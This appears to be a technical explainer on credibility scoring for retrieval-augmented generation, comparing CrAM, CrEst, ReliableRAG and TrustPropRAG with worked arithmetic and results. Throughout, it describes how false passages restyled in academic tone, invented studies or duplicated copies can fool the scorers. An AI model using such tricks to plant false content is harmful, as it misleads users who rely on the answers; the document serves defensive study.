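|---|---|---|
| Sober rewriting raises false passages, or chatty rewriting lowers true ones | Write every training passage in both styles and penalise differing verdicts | Four-cell test, with rewrites from a model that took no part in training |
| The gain shrinks with a new generator or tone | Use several generators and search for styles that confuse the scorer | The same test with another unused generator and some text by people |
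| A prompted scorer favours citations | Name the cue in the prompt before it scores | Paired edits, with citations on true passages as well as false ones |
| True passages fail after retraining | Discard rewrites that changed a claim, then reduce the weight of the style loss | Acceptance rate for true passages, by style and subject |
| Accuracy drops on new topics or publishers | Balance topics and publishers across the two labels | Test on topics and publishers missing from training |
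| An invented study raises the score | Add citation look-up, since restyled training data won't help | Bare, restyled and invented-study versions of one claim |
| Changing a dose, date or name leaves the score unchanged | Add a current reference or a search for evidence | Pairs that differ in one fact, including facts newer than the model |

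## How much the score should change the answer

Retraining and citation checks reduce a scorer's errors, but some passages will still get the wrong score, so a builder has to decide how much one score should change the answer. The system can drop passages below a threshold, give the answering model each passage's score, or reduce the model's attention to low-scoring passages.

The damage from a wrong score depends on how the system uses it. Dropping passages that score below 5 removes the pharmacist's sound blog post at 4.9 and keeps it in full at 5.1, so a small error matters a great deal near the threshold and hardly at all elsewhere. Telling the model the scores keeps every passage, but the effect depends on whether the model uses them, and models sometimes act on notices they have themselves rated untrustworthy. Scaling attention doesn't depend on how the model responds to the scores,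 but it requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most models offered only as an online service.

### How CrAM scales attention

CrAM is the best-known method for scaling attention by credibility. A language model processes text as tokens, and its attention heads control how much other tokens influence each one. For each token, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over the text it can attend to. Llama3-8B has 1,024 of these heads.

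CrAM first converts the credibility scores $S$ of the retrieved passages to a scale from 0 to 1, using min-max normalisation:

$$\bar s_i = \frac{s_i - \min(S)}{\max(S) - \min(S)}$$

The lowest-scoring passage gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Every token takes the value of its passage, and tokens outside the passages, such as those in the question, get 1. CrAM then multiplies a head's attention weights by these values and rescales the result so that it sums to 1 again:

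$$(A_h)_k^* = \mathrm{Norm}\bigl((A_h)_k \odot \bar s\bigr)$$

Here $(A_h)_k$ is the list of weights that head $h$ uses for token $k$, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists item by item.

CrAM changes only some of the heads. To choose them, Deng and colleagues took questions with one passage known to be false and measured $P_0$, the probability that the model gives the wrong answer the passage supports. They then reduced one head's attention to the false passage to zero and measured the probability again, as $P_1$. The difference is the head's indirect effect:

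$$\mathrm{IE}_h = P_0 - P_1$$

If changing a head lowers the probability of the wrong answer from 0.60 to 0.52, its indirect effect is 0.08. Deng and colleagues averaged this effect over 100 questions, ranked the heads, and used another 100 questions to decide how many of the top-ranked heads to change. Most heads had an effect close to zero.

Selecting which heads to change matters a lot for some models. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, changing every head in Llama3-8B instead of only the selected ones lowered exact match from 36.9% to 22.4%. Qwen1.5-7B lost only 1.9 points. Selection takes under 43 minutes per dataset on one graphics card, and ten questions were enough for good results. But it needs labelled false passages, and the ones in these experiments were all news-style pieces written by GPT-3.5. A builder whose collection contains other kinds of falsehood should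 select heads using examples of those.

### A small error that silences a true passage

Suppose the retriever returns four true passages and one false one. The scorer rates the true ones 8, 9, 7 and 8, and the false one 2. Someone then rewrites the false passage in an academic style, and its score rises to 9.

| Passage | Score | Weight | Score after restyling | Weight after restyling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
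| True | 8 | 0.86 | 8 | 0.5 |
| True | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| True | 7 | 0.71 | 7 | 0 |
| True | 8 | 0.86 | 8 | 0.5 |
| False | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

At first the false passage gets a weight of 0. After restyling, it gets full weight, and the true passage with a score of 7 gets 0, although that passage's text and score haven't changed. If a selected head had originally divided its attention equally among the five passages, the false one would now receive a third of the attention given to the passages, compared with a fifth without any scorer.

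The formula gives the lowest-scoring passage a weight of 0, even when every passage is true. With scores of 8.0, 8.1 and 7.9, the last passage loses all its weight over a difference that is probably noise. If all the scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, so the builder has to decide what should happen.

Using the raw score divided by 10 avoids the sudden changes. The restyled false passage would then get 9/41, or 22%, of the attention. However, this method suppresses false passages less when the scorer is right, because a false passage with a score of 2 would keep 2/34, or 6%.

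A compromise is to set a minimum range $r$, so that small differences in score can't produce large differences in weight:

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\max(S) - s_i}{\max\bigl(\max(S) - \min(S),\; r\bigr)}$$

With $r = 5$, the weights before restyling match CrAM's because those scores span 7 points. After restyling, the weights are 0.8, 1, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the true passage with a 7 keeps most of its influence and the false one gets 24% of the attention. The change is untested, but a builder could set $r$ from the spread of the scorer's scores for passages known to be true.

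These formulas limit how much influence the true passages lose to a false passage that scores 9, but they don't help the system recognise that the passage is false.

### Perfect scores and estimated scores

Deng and colleagues tested CrAM with perfect scores (10 for true passages and 1 for false ones) and with scores from GPT-3.5. The table gives exact-match rates for Llama3-8B with four true passages and one false passage. The researchers didn't run exclusion with perfect scores, but exclusion would leave only the four true passages, so the table uses the result for those four alone.

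| Use of the score | Natural Questions, perfect → GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA, perfect → GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 36.8 |
| Telling the model | 29.9 → 24.2 | 53.5 → 49.5 |
| Dropping passages | 33.1 → 26.6 | 64.3 → 57.7 |
| Scaling attention (CrAM) | 36.9 → 30.7 | 64.4 → 62.2 |

The model got 20.6% on Natural Questions without documents, which was better than it did with four true passages and one false one. Compared with no defense, CrAM added 20.9 points with perfect scores and 14.7 points, or 70% as much, with GPT-3.5's scores. GPT-3.5's AUC of 0.801 may partly reflect differences in genre between true and false passages. A scorer that relied on those differences would lose more of the benefit on a collection where true and false passages look alike.

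On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, estimated scores kept 92% of the benefit. GPT-3.5 rated passages using what it had learned in training, which may have covered more of these answers. Without documents, the answering model also did much better on TriviaQA, at 55.7%.

With GPT-3.5's scores, CrAM beat exclusion by 1.4 to 4.5 points in all six combinations of model and dataset. Part of this advantage may come from how the false passages were written. Many named the correct answer to deny it, and a model could still pick it up through the attention heads that CrAM doesn't adjust, whereas exclusion removes the hint along with the passage. Deng and colleagues tested this by replacing the correct answers in the false passages with "xxx". Llama3-8B's result with perfect scores fell from 36.9% to 33.8%, almost the same as with the four true passages alone, and in four of the six combinations CrAM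 did worse than the true passages alone. They report this test only for perfect scores, so it's unclear how much of CrAM's lead with estimated scores depends on the hint.

The effect was least predictable when the model was told the score. This helped Llama3-8B considerably, but Llama2-13B's result on TriviaQA fell from 28.0% to 23.1% even though every score was correct. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

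Li and Chen (2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their system, TrustPropRAG, estimates a trust score for each document from its relations to other documents and from simulated human labels on 30% of the collection. It can use the scores to choose the five documents the model sees, to annotate those documents in the prompt, or both.

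| Use of the trust score | Exact match | True documents among the five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 54% |
| Telling the model | 0.35 | 54% |
| Choosing the documents | 0.41 | 87% |
| Both | 0.46 | 88% |

Choosing better documents helped more than telling the model about bad ones, and doing both helped most. Annotating the documents without first optimising the trust scores gave 0.27, so annotation helped only when the scores were informative. Stronger models still benefited from the defence. Averaged over three datasets, the full system raised exact match by 0.23 for GPT-5 and 0.21 for GPT-4o-mini.

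### When most questions retrieve no false passage

In the CrAM experiments, every question came with a false passage. In practice, most questions may have none, and a scorer can then only do harm, by suppressing true passages. The main results don't include a test of CrAM on true passages alone, so they can't show how large that harm is.

On Natural Questions, dropping passages based on GPT-3.5's credibility scores raised Llama3-8B's exact match from 16.0% to 26.6%, a gain of 10.6 points on questions with a false passage. If 5% of all questions have a false passage, the gain over all questions is roughly $0.05 \times 10.6 = 0.53$ points. Dropping passages is then worthwhile only if it lowers exact match on the other 95% by less than about $0.53/0.95 = 0.56$ points.

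Four true passages added 12.5 points compared with no documents, or about 3.1 points each if they contribute equally. Dropping more than about 0.18 true passages per clean question, or 4.5% of them, would therefore cancel the gain. The passages probably repeat one another, so dropping one may lose less than 3.1 points, but dropping the only passage that contains the answer loses more.

The share of questions with a false passage matters as much as the scorer's AUC when choosing a threshold. A builder can estimate this share from a labelled sample of real queries. If the share is low, a lower threshold or a milder weighting is likely to be better, except on subjects such as drug doses, where one wrong answer can do serious harm.

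### Scoring agreement between passages

The CrAM experiments scored each passage separately. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the retrieved passages with one another. It turns each passage into a vector and gives high scores to passages whose vectors are close to the others. It uses no credibility labels or ratings from a language model.

The calculation assumes that there is an ideal true passage, with vector $\lambda^*$, which nobody can observe. Each retrieved passage has the vector $\lambda_i = \lambda^* + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is its error. The squared distance between two passages is

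$$\|\lambda_i - \lambda_j\|^2 = \|\varepsilon_i\|^2 + \|\varepsilon_j\|^2 - 2\,\varepsilon_i \cdot \varepsilon_j$$

If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the last term is zero on average. Write $\delta_{ij}$ for the average squared distance between passages $i$ and $j$, and $a_i$ for the average squared distance between passage $i$ and the ideal one. Three passages then give three equations:

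$$\delta_{ij} = a_i + a_j, \qquad \delta_{ik} = a_i + a_k, \qquad \delta_{jk} = a_j + a_k$$

Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves $2a_i$, so

$$a_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\delta_{ij} + \delta_{ik} - \delta_{jk}\bigr)$$

The credibility score is $1/a_i$. Adila and colleagues omit the brackets from the formula, so the half applies only to $\delta_{ij}$. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2021), the source of the method, gives the correct formula.

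Suppose the health agency page (A) and the textbook extract (B) are 2 apart, and the invented trial (E) is 8 from each of them.

$$a_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 8 - 8) = 1 \qquad a_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 8 - 8) = 1 \qquad a_E = \tfrac{1}{2}(8 + 8 - 2) = 7$$

The true passages score 1 and the invented trial scores 1/7. The printed formula would give A either 1 or −2, depending on which of the other two passages comes first, but a squared distance can't be negative.

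If the retriever instead returns A with two versions of the invented trial, 2 apart from each other and 8 from A, the same arithmetic gives each version of the trial a score of 1 and the health agency page a score of 1/7. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the passages are unreliable. They consider such cases rare, citing a 2016 analysis of search results by Lioma and colleagues, which predates cheap machine-written text.

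Copies can distort the score even when they are a minority, because their errors aren't independent. Two identical copies of E are 0 apart, so a calculation that uses both copies and A gives $a_E = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 8 - 8) = 0$, and the score $1/a_E$ is infinite. Using E with A and B gives $a_E = 7$, as before. Shin and colleagues handle this by forming triplets only from sources that aren't known to be correlated, but CrEst's model doesn't include those correlations. A builder can remove near-duplicates first, though a writer who responds to the score could post the same claim in several wordings.

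The estimate is also noisy because CrEst has only one vector per passage, whereas Shin and colleagues average each distance over many items that the same sources have labelled. For example, if a passage lies midway between two others, with a squared distance of 2 to each and 8 between them, its estimate is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 2 - 8) = -2$. CrEst reduces the noise by using several embedding models, which turn text into vectors.

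CrEst's results are promising, but they are better evidence about irrelevant passages than false ones, because the passages came from ordinary retrieval, where a useless passage is usually off topic. With Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, CrEst raised the share of answers containing the correct one from 59.7% to 64.3% when it gave the model the scores, and to 61.4% when it scaled attention. With Gemma 7B on HotPotQA, however, giving the model the scores lowered accuracy from 26.6% to 22.6%.

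Adila and colleagues also replaced correct answers with other names of the same type in 20% to 80% of the documents. CrEst performed better than the InstructRAG defence. But as the share of altered documents grew, their distances became similar to those of the unaltered documents.

Scoring by agreement doesn't entirely remove the effect of style either, since vectors can reflect tone and genre as well as content. The pharmacist's chatty post might be further from the health agency page than a sober false passage is. A tester can check this by restyling one true passage and seeing whether its distance from the others changes. The tester can also insert "not" into a passage, which reverses the claim but may hardly change the vector.

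### Scoring single facts

ReliableRAG rates subject-relation-object triples such as (antibiotics, shorten, common cold) instead of whole documents, so it removes most of the prose before scoring. Credibility counts for 60% of a triple's ranking and relevance to the question for 40%. ReliableRAG then combines the best triples into short chains of facts that together answer the question.

The system can give the answering model either the selected triples or the documents they came from. Jiang and colleagues tested both versions on questions that need several documents, with one false document per question. The table shows exact-match rates for Llama3-8B with perfect credibility scores and with scores estimated by GLM-4-Flash.

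| Method | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Telling the model, perfect → estimated | 48.4 → 38.5 | 30.7 → 23.4 | 20.1 → 15.3 |
| Dropping documents, estimated | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| CrAM, perfect → estimated | 50.8 → 33.4 | 20.0 → 19.2 | 19.8 → 8.3 |
| ReliableRAG with triples, perfect → estimated | 53.4 → 40.3 | 45.4 → 29.9 | 29.1 → 19.5 |
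| ReliableRAG with documents, perfect → estimated | 55.1 → 32.3 | 43.7 → 23.6 | 30.9 → 17.6 |

Returning whole documents works slightly better than returning triples on two of the three datasets when the credibility scores are perfect. With estimated scores, whole documents do worse on all three, by up to 8 points, and on HotPotQA they do worse than telling the model the scores. A document selected for one credible triple is returned with its false sentences included. Triples also use far fewer tokens, about 156 per HotPotQA question compared with 580 for ordinary retrieval.

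When estimated scores replaced perfect ones, CrAM lost 17.4 points on HotPotQA here, compared with 6.2 on Natural Questions in its own paper, even though GLM-4-Flash's AUC of 0.86 for documents was higher than GPT-3.5's 0.801. Min-max normalisation may partly explain the larger loss. If the false document doesn't have the lowest score, a true one gets a weight of 0, and a question that needs two documents can fail when either is missing. The comparison is loose because the datasets and false documents also differ, but it suggests that AUC alone is a poor guide to how much an imperfect scorer will damage the answers.

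CrAM also did worse than exclusion in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, whereas Deng and colleagues found that it did better. Jiang and colleagues' exclusion method also tells the model the scores, and its results were nearly identical to those from telling the model the scores without excluding anything. Its fixed threshold probably removed very few documents, so the comparison is a weak test of dropping them.

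Much of ReliableRAG's gain seems to come from organising the facts. Without the evaluation step, which rates credibility and relevance, the triple version got 37.8% on HotPotQA, 30.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 17.2% on MuSiQue. With estimated credibility, it got 40.3%, 29.9% and 19.5%. The scorer added about 2 points on HotPotQA and MuSiQue and nothing on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whereas perfect scores would have added 12 to 16 points on all three. In the document version, estimated scores added 8 to 9 points.

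Extraction removes some cues and keeps others.

| In the passage | After extraction |
|---|---|
| Sober tone, headings, length | Mostly gone |
| Title | Kept, since the extractor treats it as an entity |
| "Contrary to popular belief" | Can become the relation in a triple |
| Named journal, date, number of patients | Kept if the extractor includes them |
| "May", "in mice" | Easily lost |

A rhetorical phrase can survive extraction into triples. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a false document claims that, contrary to popular belief, the University of Oregon's mascot deal with Walt Disney featured Mickey Mouse. The deal actually featured Donald Duck. One extracted triple has the document's title as its subject, "popular misconception" as its relation, and the true account as its object. This triple loses the document's tone but still presents the truth as a common mistake.

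Invented evidence can survive in the same way. "A trial of 412 adults found that antibiotics halve the length of colds" might become (trial of 412 adults, found, antibiotics halve the length of colds). The evaluator can't determine whether an unfamiliar trial took place. Scoring the medical claim separately would help if the evaluator can judge claims about colds. A lost qualification can instead turn a careful statement about mice into a false one about people.

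The evaluator's AUC is lower for triples (0.67) than for documents (0.86), perhaps partly because extraction removes stylistic cues that separated Wikipedia from machine-written text. If so, 0.67 is closer to how well the evaluator judges content. A tester could check this by extracting triples from a bare claim, a restyled version and a version with an invented study, then scoring all three sets. Any difference between the first two scores would mean that style had affected the extraction.

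### Monitoring a scorer in use

A scorer that passes its tests at launch can get worse without any change to its code. New text generators write in new ways, writers adapt to what gets past the scorer, and the company that provides a prompted scorer's model may update it. The builder should repeat the four-cell test and the invented-evidence test whenever a new generator comes into wide use or the scorer's model changes. Each repeat should use both a fixed test set and a fresh one, because a drop on the fixed set means the scorer has changed, while a drop on only the fresh set means the new text is harder.

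Fact-checking should concentrate on high-scoring passages, because a false passage that scores 9 does the most damage and nothing else in the system is likely to flag it. Suppose checkers examine 200 random passages that scored 8 or more and find 10 false ones. The estimated share of false passages is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 9%. If they find none, the true share could still be as high as 1.5%. Sampling passages in proportion to how often they reach the answering model gives a better measure of the harm to users.

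Checkers shouldn't see the score, and they should look up the claims instead of judging how the passage reads. In *The Facade of Truth*, experts without a search engine rated most of the fabricated evidence credible, so checkers who only read the passage could make the same mistakes as the scorer.

False rejects are harder to notice because users never see the passages the system drops. The builder has to log these passages, note the style of each, and sample from them. Suppose the system accepts 9,000 passages in a month and rejects 1,000, and checkers examine 100 from each group.

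| | True, plain style | True, authoritative style | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of 100 checked | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Rejected, of 100 checked | 30 | 10 | 60 |

Scaling up the samples gives about 900 accepted and 300 rejected true passages in plain style, a rejection rate of 25%. For authoritative style, it gives about 7,200 accepted and 100 rejected, a rate of 1.4%. True passages were therefore about 18 times as likely to be rejected if they were written in plain style. The rejected sample alone would show that 40% of rejects were true, but it would not show this difference in rejection rates.

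The checkers' verdicts can also correct the scores of related passages. TrustPropRAG does this by giving similar trust scores to documents that support each other and opposite ones to documents that contradict each other. If A and E contradict each other, their trust scores $\tau_A$ and $\tau_E$ should add up to about 1, and a checker's label $y$ should pull $\tau_E$ towards it. With equal weights, the system minimises

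$$(\tau_A + \tau_E - 1)^2 + (\tau_E - y)^2$$

A checker who labels E false ($y = 0$) lowers E's trust score to 0 and raises A's to 1. A checker who wrongly labels E true ($y = 1$) does the reverse, so one mistake can lower the trust score of a sound passage that nobody has reviewed.

Li and Chen found that feedback still improved answers when 40% of the labels were wrong. But they flipped those labels at random, and relations between documents can partly cancel random errors. Reviewers who trust sober prose would repeat the same mistake on similar passages, and the links between those passages could reinforce it. Their main tests also used simulated sources that never mixed true and false documents, which makes trust easier to spread. Exact match was 0.49 with those source links, 0.44 without them, and 0.31 with no defence.

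The builder should also test the system with the scorer on and off, using a fixed set of questions that includes many for which every retrieved passage is true. If answers to those questions are worse with the scorer on, it is suppressing useful text. The quickest remedy is to reduce the scorer's influence, by lowering the threshold or raising the minimum range, while investigating the cause. This is much easier if those settings are separate from the scorer.
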